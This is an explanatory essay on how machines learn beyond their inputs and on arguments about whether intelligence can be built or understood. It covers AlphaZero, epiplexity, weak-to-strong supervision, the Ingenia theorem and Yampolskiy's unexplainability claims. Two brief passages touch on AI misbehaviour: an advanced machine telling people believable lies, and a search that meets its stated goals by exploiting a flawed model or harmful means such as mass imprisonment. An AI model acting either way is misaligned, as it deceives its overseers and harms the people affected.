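Data can supply a model with a lot of information. Karpathy's small language model learns from names spelled with 27 symbols, so each character carries up to log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, though the true figure is lower because some letters are more common than others. Commercial language models learn from vast amounts of text, and much of their information about the world must come from the people who wrote it.

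Feedback usually supplies much less information, as Turing noted about rewards and punishments. A game of chess may last for hours, but its result is a win, a draw or a loss, which is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The loser also can't tell from the result which move was the mistake.

Some of the strongest game-playing programs got nearly all their skill by working out the consequences of information they already had, and people run computers for months to do the same. This is puzzling because, in the standard mathematical theories of information, such computation adds essentially no information.

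### AlphaZero's self-play

The clearest example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published it in *Science* in 2018. They gave it the rules, but no human games and no advice about good play. At its centre is a neural network that takes a position and returns two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of the final result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Training went like this:

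1. The network starts with random weights, so its suggestions are worthless.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it explores 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that it has not yet explored much. It uses the network to estimate the positions it reaches and passes those estimates back towards the current position.
3. It then picks a move, mostly one that it explored often. Some random noise makes sure that it also tries moves the network would have neglected.
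4. When the game ends, the program stores every position, together with how often it explored each move there and who won.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities come closer to those counts, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
6. The program plays more games with the improved network, and the process repeats.

The loop works because looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network's immediate guess. The network improves by learning to guess what the search would have chosen, and the next search begins from better guesses. The rules determine who won each game, and those results correct the network's errors. In the early games checkmates happen more or less by accident, but the network learns from each one that the positions just before it were winning. Later searches favour moves that lead to those positions, and the network then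 learns to recognise the positions that come before them. Samuel's program had also learned from looking ahead, but he had given it the features to look for, whereas AlphaZero had to find its own.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself over about nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. After about four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess engines. In a match of 1,000 games, the fully trained AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. This comes close to answering Ashby's question. AlphaZero looks ahead much further than its designers could, but it beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's some 60 million, so its advantage must have come largely from better judgement.

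The source of that judgement is harder to identify. At 1.6 bits each, the results of 44 million games could have carried at most about 70 million bits, or nearly 9 megabytes. But the program worked out those results itself from the rules, so they are part of the computation rather than information from outside. DeepMind supplied only the rules of chess, the learning procedure and some random numbers. As Finzi and colleagues point out, the rules and the procedure are simple to describe, but what the program learned about openings, tactics and the values of pieces takes up megabytes of weights.

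### How computation can yield something new to learn

Two standard measures of information seem to rule out a program learning more than its designer put into it. Shannon's theory measures how unpredictable a message is, and a program's output cannot be more unpredictable than its input. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the data. A million digits of π look random, but a short program prints them, so by this measure they contain very little information. AlphaZero's weights also contain very little, since the rules and the training procedure are enough to produce them.

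Finzi and colleagues argue that both measures give strange results because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For anyone but such an observer, a description of AlphaZero is very different from the outcome of running it for thousands of hours. They therefore propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from some data.

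It works as follows. Take all the programs that can predict the data within a fixed amount of computing time. Each has a cost in bits:

cost = length of the program + bits needed to correct its predictions

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that gives the smallest total when its length is added to the bits of correction it needs. Those bits measure how random the data still look. For a thousand tosses of a coin, the best program just predicts "half and half" every time. It is very short but needs a thousand bits of correction, so the epiplexity is low and the randomness high. For a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, both are low. Epiplexity is high only when the data have so many useful regularities that a long program gives the smallest total. To estimate it, the researchers train neural networks on the data and measure how far, and for how long, the error keeps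 falling.

They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible patterns for three cells, so a complete rule is a list of eight answers, or 8 bits. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They compared three rules:

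| Rule | What the models learned | Randomness left | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Nearly perfect prediction, very soon | Low | Low |
| 30 | Nothing | High | Low |
| 54 | More and more, as training went on | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of work to apply, but only rule 54 produces much that is worth learning, such as patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. This supports the claim that computation alone can produce something new to learn, though it also shows that computation often doesn't.

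In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the last row directly with models that could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, direct prediction did better, and the models learned more about the patterns as their computing power grew. Beyond a certain point, measured epiplexity dropped sharply and the step-by-step models suddenly did better, probably because they had found the 8-bit rule and were applying it. A learner with enough computing power to apply the rule doesn't need to know about the patterns, so in this case the extra knowledge was a substitute for computing power.

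*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to markets and considers a program that simulates financial crises. A model can learn from the simulated prices because it does not have the simulator's code. With the code, it may have far less left to learn. This raises a difficulty for the claim that AlphaZero's knowledge of chess was new to its designers, since they had all the code. But having the code only helps someone who can run it, and the designers could not run it by hand, just as Samuel could not do his program's sums by hand.

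The theory has acknowledged limits. The existence proof for data with high epiplexity guarantees only a very modest amount of structure, and the stronger evidence comes from experiments. Epiplexity also measures how much a system has learned, regardless of whether any of it is useful for a particular task, so a program could learn a vast amount about rule 54 without getting better at chess.

### Learners that surpass their teachers

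AlphaZero had no human teachers, but most systems today begin by imitating people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of games between weak chess players to test whether an imitator can become better than the people it imitates.

The researchers drew three training sets from about a billion games on the website Lichess, excluding players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. For each set, they trained a model with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the record of a game. The models weren't given player ratings, the rules or a view of the board, and they received no reward for winning. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

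The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

The gain came from the way the models chose their moves. Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move, and the others make six different mistakes, 10 percent each. A model that copies these frequencies will find the best move 40 percent of the time, like the average player, but a model that always plays the most common move will find it every time. A setting called temperature controls this. At a temperature of 1 the model copies the frequencies, and close to 0 it nearly always picks the most common move, which is like taking a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model at a temperature of 1 can never beat the best player it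 imitates, and their models surpassed the players only at low temperatures. Most of the benefit came in a small number of positions where a single blunder would have been serious.

A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If 60 percent of players fall into the same trap, the model will fall into it every time. The researchers found that models trained on less varied games did not surpass their players.

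*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways in which an imitator can surpass its sources. It can combine the knowledge of specialists, provided they mostly speak about their own fields. It can also combine pieces of their knowledge in ways that none of them did, if the data contain enough examples of such combinations. The paper's framework does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills. Imitation is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaZero that machines can exceed their makers as a group, since a model that outplays each of a million people may use only knowledge that those people already have between them.

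Predicting data can nevertheless require more than generating it did. Finzi and colleagues cite an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that can name the murderer before a detective novel reveals it must have worked out the answer from the clues. The novelist did not have to, because she could choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. The researchers built a simple version with sequences of eight symbols, in which a table gives the chance that each symbol follows another. The program that wrote the sequences just used the table. The models received the table with some parts missing and learned to estimate those parts from the sequence so far, a method the program did not contain.

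OpenAI researchers studied a different kind of teacher in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues. They wanted to know what happens when people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model to stand in for the people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap the large model had closed between the small model's score and the score it would have reached with correct labels:

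gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 and a student trained on correct labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap. The large models consistently did better than their teachers. GPT-4 recovered close to 80 percent of the gap on language tasks with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and an extra training term that reinforced its own confident answers. It recovered far less when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

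GPT-4 had already learned to understand language from its earlier training on text, so the small model cannot have taught it that. The labels mainly determined which of its abilities GPT-4 used. As in the plumber example, a small selection by the teacher led to a much larger one that depended on knowledge from elsewhere. This result offers some hope that people could direct a system that knows more than they do, but it doesn't show that a weak teacher can create abilities the student lacks.

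### Telling better from worse

All these methods need a way to distinguish better results from worse ones. The rules of chess determine who has won with almost no computation and no error, so AlphaZero can safely play millions of games unsupervised. The models that imitated weak players had no such signal, and depended instead on people agreeing on good moves more often than on any particular bad one. This fails where most people are wrong. Pseudorandom sequences are even harder, because a learner of limited power can't tell whether one guess is closer than another.

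Many of the problems people most want help with offer no quick way to judge an attempted solution. Ashby hoped that his amplifier would solve social and economic problems, and suggested asking it for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine could easily check these conditions, but it would have to wait months or years to see how each attempt affected a real country. Ashby proposed running the search in a model of the country, where trials are fast. The machine would then find whatever works in the model, including solutions that work only because the model is wrong.

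The conditions may also leave out something that people want, as the goal of Wiener's bottle factory did. A country could meet all three by putting a large part of its population in prison. The flaw in that solution is obvious, but it would be harder to notice a flaw in a solution that people do not fully understand, and a machine that is better at searching can find more solutions of that kind.

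## Whether intelligence must be understood before it can be built

Some people who accept that machines can learn still doubt that anyone could build an intelligent one. They argue that building something requires a theory of how it works, and that nobody has a theory of intelligence. If they are right, the argument applies to learning machines as much as to programmed ones, since whoever sets up the training would need the theory too.

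The second premise, that we don't understand intelligence, is close to true. Nobody can say which steps in a brain produce a proof or a joke, and researchers don't even agree on what intelligence is. The argument therefore depends on the first premise, that intelligence must be understood before it can be built.

### Things that worked before anyone could explain them

The human brain is a counterexample, because natural selection produced it when there was nobody to have any of the five kinds of understanding. Animals varied and passed on their traits, and those that coped badly left fewer descendants. This test of results was the nearest thing to understanding in the process. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses evolution to reject the idea that people must understand intelligence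 to produce it, though it allows that understanding may still help in practice.

A defender of the premise can reply that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals, and that nobody was building anything. Selective breeding comes closer to building. Shepherds bred better sheepdogs long before Gregor Mendel worked out the basic rules of inheritance in the 1860s. They picked the parents, could roughly predict what the puppies would be like, and could test the grown dogs on sheep. They knew nothing about genes, or about the nerve cells that make a dog herd. But they started with a working dog, so breeding only shows that people can improve an intelligent thing without understanding it.

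Engineers have also made new things without a full theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines. Newcomen understood the pistons and valves well enough to know what each part did and trace a fault to its cause, but he did not know the physics that determines how much work a given amount of heat can do, or why there is a limit. "A theory of how it works" can therefore mean very different amounts of knowledge.

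Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Aircraft designers had to learn about lift, partly by testing wings, but they could ignore most of how a bird works. By analogy, the builders of an intelligent machine would need some knowledge, but not necessarily of how the brain produces intelligence.

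People used tide tables to predict high and low water, and could check the predictions, long before anyone knew what caused the tides. Radboud University gives this example in a report on the work of the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, to argue that an AI model which predicts human behaviour does not thereby explain it. That seems right, but the example is less clear on whether intelligence must be understood before it can be built. A tide table predicts tides without producing them, and someone might say that an AI model likewise predicts intelligent behaviour without being intelligent. However, a sailor only wants to know when he can leave the harbour, and the table is good enough for that. The claim that machines can outperform people is also about results, which a machine could achieve without anyone being able to explain intelligence.

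### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have a more specific reason for thinking that builders need a theory they cannot get. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. With one step that Rapaport takes from the book's opening pages, their argument is:

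1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which is a complex system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets the model run on a computer.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software.
4. Therefore nobody can engineer it.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) revised and expanded the book for a second edition but kept its core argument, which still rests on the first two premises.

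A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, has two features that make it hard to predict. Averages lose essential information about it, and its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A die has neither feature, since the average of many throws contains all there is to know about the next one. In a conversation, however, what someone says may depend on a remark from an hour ago, and you can't predict it from the average of a thousand other conversations. Rapaport grants for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system, but asks whether thinking has to be one. He also notes that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems rejects the view that nobody can ever understand such systems.

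Rapaport's main objection is to the second premise, which he thinks treats two claims as one: that mathematicians have no method today for modelling complex systems, and that there cannot be such a method. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but mostly give evidence for the first, by arguing that each existing method is inadequate. They compare their result to the halting problem, where Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. They offer no comparable proof, and at the crucial point they appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who in their view ruled out the necessary advance. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus, and added, "We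 are not holding our breath." Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus either.

The third premise looks weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner workings in detail, from simulating it, which requires only the same outputs from the same inputs. A machine can have human-level intelligence without emulating any particular person's brain, as long as it performs within the range that people do, and people make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, but no human driver is that reliable. Every model, including the one in a driver's head, leaves out most of the world, and a driver who tried to take in everything would be too slow to drive. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the only way to reach the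 Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

They partly answer the point that designers can train a network without first modelling the brain. A trained network is itself a mathematical model, so if no mathematical model can fit the behaviour of a complex system, training won't produce one that does. They apply this to language, for which they say there is "no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material", meaning that past conversations are not a fair sample of future ones. With training, designers no longer need a theory, but there is no guarantee that the data contain enough for a machine to learn from, or that it could learn in a reasonable time.

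### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to prove that it could not. Unlike many sceptics, they accept for the purposes of the proof that thinking is a form of computation, so that a machine could in principle do it. They deny that anybody could find the right program by learning from data.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real one. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people respond to them, free of error and bias. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She also has a guarantee that a suitable program exists within her computer's memory. Her task is to find a program that meets this condition:

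share of situations with a human-like response ≥ chance level + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation, and the chance level is the share of all possible responses that would be human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If each situation has two possible responses and one is human-like, guessing is right 50 percent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, Dr. Ingenia's program passes if it is right 51 percent of the time. Her method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success likewise shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

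According to the theorem, even this easy-looking task is intractable. In this branch of mathematics, a problem is tractable if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. When n goes from 10 to 100, a method that takes n² steps goes from 100 steps to 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps goes from about a thousand to about a million trillion trillion, more than any computer could finish.

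To show that the task is of the hopeless kind, van Rooij and colleagues connected it to a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had studied in 2022. Somebody supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts every label perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The puzzle is to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve it as follows:

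1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as human responses.
2. Run the learning method on them several times, to get several programs.
3. Test each program on fresh examples.
4. If the best one clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does.

If the learning method were fast, all of this would be fast too. But Hirahara proved that the puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to solve it would also give fast ways to solve a huge family of problems that nobody has yet solved quickly. The proof therefore rules out a fast learning method for Dr. Ingenia, assuming that those other problems have no fast solutions, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

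Van Rooij and colleagues concluded from the theorem that any AI people make in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They applied this to single abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to whole minds. Building a mind piece by piece would not help either, because engineers who could make and join the pieces in a reasonable time would have solved a problem that, according to the theorem, they can't solve.

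### Why the theorem would also rule out recognising pictures

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the mistake in the first step of the procedure. He pointed out that Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, whereas the proof uses it on whatever strings the puzzle contains. Learning to talk by listening to people does not teach a child to predict a cipher machine. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could generate. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s, and it does not settle whether such a method can learn human behaviour.

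Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human-like behaviour" with "naming the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so if the proof were sound, it would show that no machine could feasibly learn to name the pictures. But machines learned to do this more than a decade ago. A similar substitution would even "prove" that a machine cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

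This objection defeats the proof but does not show that its conclusion is false. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that people can build AGI by training, and he considers what it would take to repair the argument. Its defenders would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to account for how real learning methods suit some patterns more than others. Networks designed for images, for example, learn natural photographs unusually easily, and a method that nobody has tried might learn human behaviour unusually easily too.

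According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues stress that the theorem covers only patterns of data from which a fast program can draw examples. He replies that a great many of these patterns still have nothing to do with people. Human behaviour has a lot of structure, as when chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. One could object that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, so their behaviour includes the unlearnable patterns, but Guerzhoy doubts that people do this for arbitrary procedures. A person who enciphers messages with a secret key does produce text that no machine could learn to predict, but a machine can fail to predict it and still be as intelligent as the person. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026.

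Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also uses evolution against claims of this sort. He argues that a physical process on Earth produced beings who can speak, so if producing them is an intractable problem, either the supposedly hard problems are easy or something exponentially unlikely happened here. I think this is less convincing than his first objection.

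Intractability describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, so an intractable problem could still be solved once, at one size, given a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years.

### Chollet on machines that design better machines

Even if people can build an intelligent machine without a theory of intelligence, that machine may or may not be able to start an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine rapidly designs a better one. François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that it could not. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet wrote that intelligence depends on its situation and that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argued that people's environment, rather than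 their brains, currently limits what they can do, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. A machine that improved only its own "brain" would therefore gain little.

Mind Matters (2018) also quotes the essay's point that human brains come with built-in assumptions about having hands, a mouth and movable eyes. It reports his forecast that intelligence will keep increasing with civilisation and AI, but at the linear pace he attributed to other scientific achievements.

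The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with part of this. He wrote that high intelligence alone has rarely given individuals a large influence on history, citing the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thought Chollet was wrong about the pace of science. Science has sped up because scientists use its results to make more progress, as when quantum physics leads to better computers, which then help physicists. He added that a simulated population of average people would also speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

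In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet is less absolute than the title of his essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", suggests. He accepts that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and that self-improving systems are real. But he expects these systems to run into bottlenecks, because improving one part of a system leaves another part holding it back. If a research project spent half its time on thinking and half on experiments, a machine that thought infinitely fast would only halve the total. Barak would presumably reply that better tools speed up the experiments too. Either way, the argument is about how fast machines improve, and even linear progress would eventually take them past human ability unless something stopped it.

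### Testing the arguments on the systems of 2026

The language models of 2026 hold long conversations on almost any subject, write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems. Their developers trained them without a theory of intelligence. If solving such problems takes any intelligence, the premise that building intelligence requires a theory of it is false. A defender of the premise can reply that solving them takes no intelligence, and Rapaport himself thought in 2023 that chatbots only appeared to understand and reason. But then the premise no longer supports the conclusion that people cannot build a machine that outperforms them, since a machine could outperform them while only appearing to understand.

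Landgrebe and Smith made a more specific claim in their first edition, that it was "impossible to even begin to collect the gigantic amounts of data" needed to train a network whose responses would suit any given conversation as a whole. Developers have since collected enough data to train models whose responses usually do. Rapaport thought that ChatGPT's arguably did already. The second edition still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". That claim may still be true if mastery means never giving an unsuitable reply, but people have not mastered language by that standard either.

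The conclusions van Rooij and colleagues drew also conflict with the record. They wrote that the AI systems people actually produce fail even the theorem's low standard of being slightly more human-like than chance. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible replies of 100 characters, if each character is a letter or a space. Even if a billion billion of them would be suitable in some situation, a random reply would have about one chance in 10¹²⁵ of being suitable. A chatbot that gave a suitable reply one time in a hundred would vastly exceed chance, and current chatbots do far better than that. A defender could say that the standard concerns performance as situations grow longer without limit. No record of actual conversations could refute that defense, but a standard read this way implies nothing about situations of the length that people deal with.

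The record is less informative about Chollet's argument. Developers now use language models to write software for training new ones, which fits Barak's point about tools, but Chollet accepts that this kind of acceleration happens. The dispute is over whether bottlenecks will restrain it, and a few years of fast progress are compatible with either answer.

Present systems cannot refute the claim that no machine will ever match people at everything, but their shortcomings do not show that later systems must also fall short. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with a fully human command of language, they will demonstrate it before anyone can prove such a system is possible.

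## Whether some machine reasoning is beyond human understanding in principle

People who build a machine without a theory of intelligence may not understand what it does. That ignorance might be temporary, but some writers claim that people will never understand certain machine decisions, however long they study them. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) wrote in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions of a superintelligence will never be explainable, "even in principle".

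### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. He defines incomprehensibility as the inability of any human to completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation of certain decisions. He means the first as a limit on the machine and the second as a limit on its audience, but as worded they are almost the same claim. If nobody can understand any accurate explanation of a decision, then no explanation of it is both accurate and comprehensible to people, and vice versa.

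Yampolskiy argues that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable. His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant to approve or refuse the loan. Listing all hundred facts and the network's weights would be exact but useless to the applicant. Naming only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

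Some short explanations are exact, however. Suppose a bank's program approves any applicant who scores zero or more. A recent bankruptcy subtracts 60 points, and everything else on the form can add at most 40. "We refused you because of the bankruptcy" is then accurate, since no change to the other 99 facts would have altered the decision. A close decision that depends on small contributions from all hundred facts has no such explanation. Yampolskiy's definitions cover only "certain decisions", so his argument requires only some cases of this kind.

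### The counting argument

Yampolskiy uses data compression to argue that some machine reasoning must be beyond human understanding. He reasons that a useful explanation must be simpler than a printout of the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. He treats this as the problem of shortening a file without losing information, and mathematicians have proved that no method can shorten every file.

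The proof only requires counting. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. To shorten one of them by 10 bits or more, a method must give it a description of its own that is at most 10 bits long. There are 1,024 descriptions of exactly 10 bits, 512 of 9 bits, and so on down to a single empty one, which makes 2,047 in all. At most 2,047 of the million or so strings can therefore lose 10 bits, which is fewer than one in 512. The same holds for strings of any length n of at least 10:

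share that can lose 10 bits or more ≤ (2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1) ÷ 2ⁿ < 1/512

Fewer than one in 500,000 can lose 20 bits.

Most strings picked at random cannot be compressed much, but ordinary compression programs routinely cut English text to less than half its size, because English sentences are a tiny and very regular minority of all possible strings of letters. A machine's decisions come from a program that training has fitted to regularities in the world, so there is no reason to expect them to resemble random strings either.

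Compressing something is also different from explaining it. A short program could reproduce AlphaZero's weights without explaining a single move. Nobody can compress a typical record of a thousand coin tosses, yet it contains nothing to understand. An explanation of one decision needs to preserve far less information than a compressed copy of the model. The bankruptcy explanation is exact even though it leaves out nearly everything about the bank's program.

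Yampolskiy argues that a machine limited to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. That may be true, but the counting argument gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

### What people lose without complete accuracy

An explanation doesn't have to be completely accurate. By that standard, physicists and doctors would have explained very little. Newton's theory of gravitation accounts for the motion of the planets, though it gets the orbit of Mercury wrong by about an eightieth of a degree per century. A doctor attributes a heart attack to a blocked artery without describing every cell in the heart. Both explanations leave things out but still let people predict what will happen and act on those predictions.

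Yampolskiy partly accepts this consequence. He calls people "black boxes" too, noting that they can't say how they recognise faces and often make up reasons for what they have done. He suggests that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. If so, it is not a problem specific to machines.

How much an approximate explanation loses depends on where its errors fall. Suppose an approximate account of a bank's program gives the right answer for 99 percent of a million applicants. If the 10,000 exceptions are scattered at random, the bank might accept them. If they all live in the same town, the account leaves out the fact that most needed explaining. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough, because people need to know which cases an explanation gets wrong as well as how many.

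Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced machine could tell people believable lies suited to what they can understand. Physicists do not face this problem, because planets don't choose the approximations used to describe them. People can partly guard against such lies by testing the machine's explanations. If the bank's program still refuses the applicant after someone deletes the bankruptcy from the form, the explanation was false or at least incomplete.

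### Long proofs and large minds

In arguing for incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy changes what he means by an explanation. In the mortgage example, an explanation described what caused the decision, but here it is ideally a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess machine might justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Good players could follow that proof, so it is another exception to his rule that no explanation is both accurate and understandable. He argues that because proofs can be arbitrarily long, some will be too long for anyone to survey.

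Mathematicians already have a proof too long for anyone to read in full. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a textbook's account of its history. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that was short enough to read, and people widely accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. The first correct proof came in the 1970s and relied on a computer to go through a very large number of cases. That proof has held up, and a computer has since checked it in full formal detail. People can therefore establish that the theorem is true, although no one has followed every step. Still, each case is simple enough for a person to check, and only the number of cases prevents anyone from checking them all.

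Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy argues that if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. This argument can't apply to the causes of a decision, because a program reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, and a record of those steps proves that it gave that output. Gödel's result could apply to whether the decision was right, but if no proof of that exists in a system, the machine can't find one there either.

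Yampolskiy's most general argument is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have many more. He concludes that people can never fully understand such a mind, because they could not have a separate mental state for each of its states. But understanding rarely requires that. Suppose a brain could store a million billion bits, and engineers built a counter with ten times as many binary digits. The counter would have vastly more possible states than the brain, yet a child can learn that it works by adding one and carrying when necessary. The argument could work only for minds too irregular to summarize this way, and Yampolskiy doesn't show that a superintelligence would be one.

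### Charlesworth's theorem

Arthur Charlesworth, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, proved a limit that holds regardless of how long a proof is or how much a person can remember. He wanted a result that applied to real people. Gödel's does not, because a standard logical system that contains one contradiction can prove anything, including that 0 = 1, whereas people regularly contradict themselves without coming to believe everything.

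His Comprehensibility Theorem, which he published in 2006 and explained at length in the 2014 article, concerns halting problems, which ask whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Many mathematical questions take this form. For example, the four-colour theorem is true exactly if a program that searches for a map needing five colours never stops. In Charlesworth's summary, if an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about how correct a piece of software is, it can also deduce that the software lacks the agent's own capability for solving halting problems. The idea of the proof is as follows:

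1. Take any program S that tries to answer halting problems. It may often be wrong, or give no answer.
2. From S, construct another program, S′, that asks S whether S′ will stop and then does the opposite. If S answers "It stops", S′ runs for ever. If S answers "It never stops", S′ stops. If S gives no answer, S′ waits for ever.
3. Whatever happens, S fails on the question about S′, because it is either wrong or silent.
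4. Someone who can prove whether S is wrong about S′, and what S answers if it does answer, can work out what S′ really does. That person has solved a problem that S cannot.

Suppose S can solve every halting problem that a certain group of people can. By the theorem, those people cannot deduce the required facts about S, because doing so would let them solve a problem that S can't.

The theorem assumes that whatever S outputs is an attempt to answer the halting problem it received. It also assumes that the agent gives its proofs in a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, proves no false arithmetical statements, and has certain true statements about programs such as S′ among its axioms. For every program, the agent must be able to prove whether S answers wrongly about it. The agent must also be able to prove what S answers, where a proof exists, and to combine these results in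 a few simple steps. It may make any number of errors outside its proofs about S.

Requiring a person to prove, for every program, whether S is wrong about it is an extremely strict test of understanding, because people would fail it even for a program that answers "It stops" to every question. Anyone can understand that program at a glance, but proving in every case whether its answer is wrong would mean proving whether each program stops. Turing's result rules that out for proofs in any sound system whose axioms a computer can list.

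Charlesworth notes that the demand could be much weaker, and the proof uses only the question about S′. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) states a later result about such a question. Either no computer program can accurately simulate an agent's answers, or there is a particular halting problem that the agent cannot answer correctly. If a simulation exists, people can construct the problem from it. The result applies to any finite group of people working without outside help, and Charlesworth concludes that the group could not fully master software that simulated it.

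A question about an agent's own answer can be impossible for that agent to answer correctly, and this has little to do with a lack of intelligence. A person asked "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" is wrong whether she says yes or no, but a bystander can get it right just by listening to her. Charlesworth's halting problem is similar, because it involves a program that contains a simulation of the agent and does the opposite of what the agent answers. He adds that the same agent might accept the correct answer if someone presented it as a plain statement of arithmetic.

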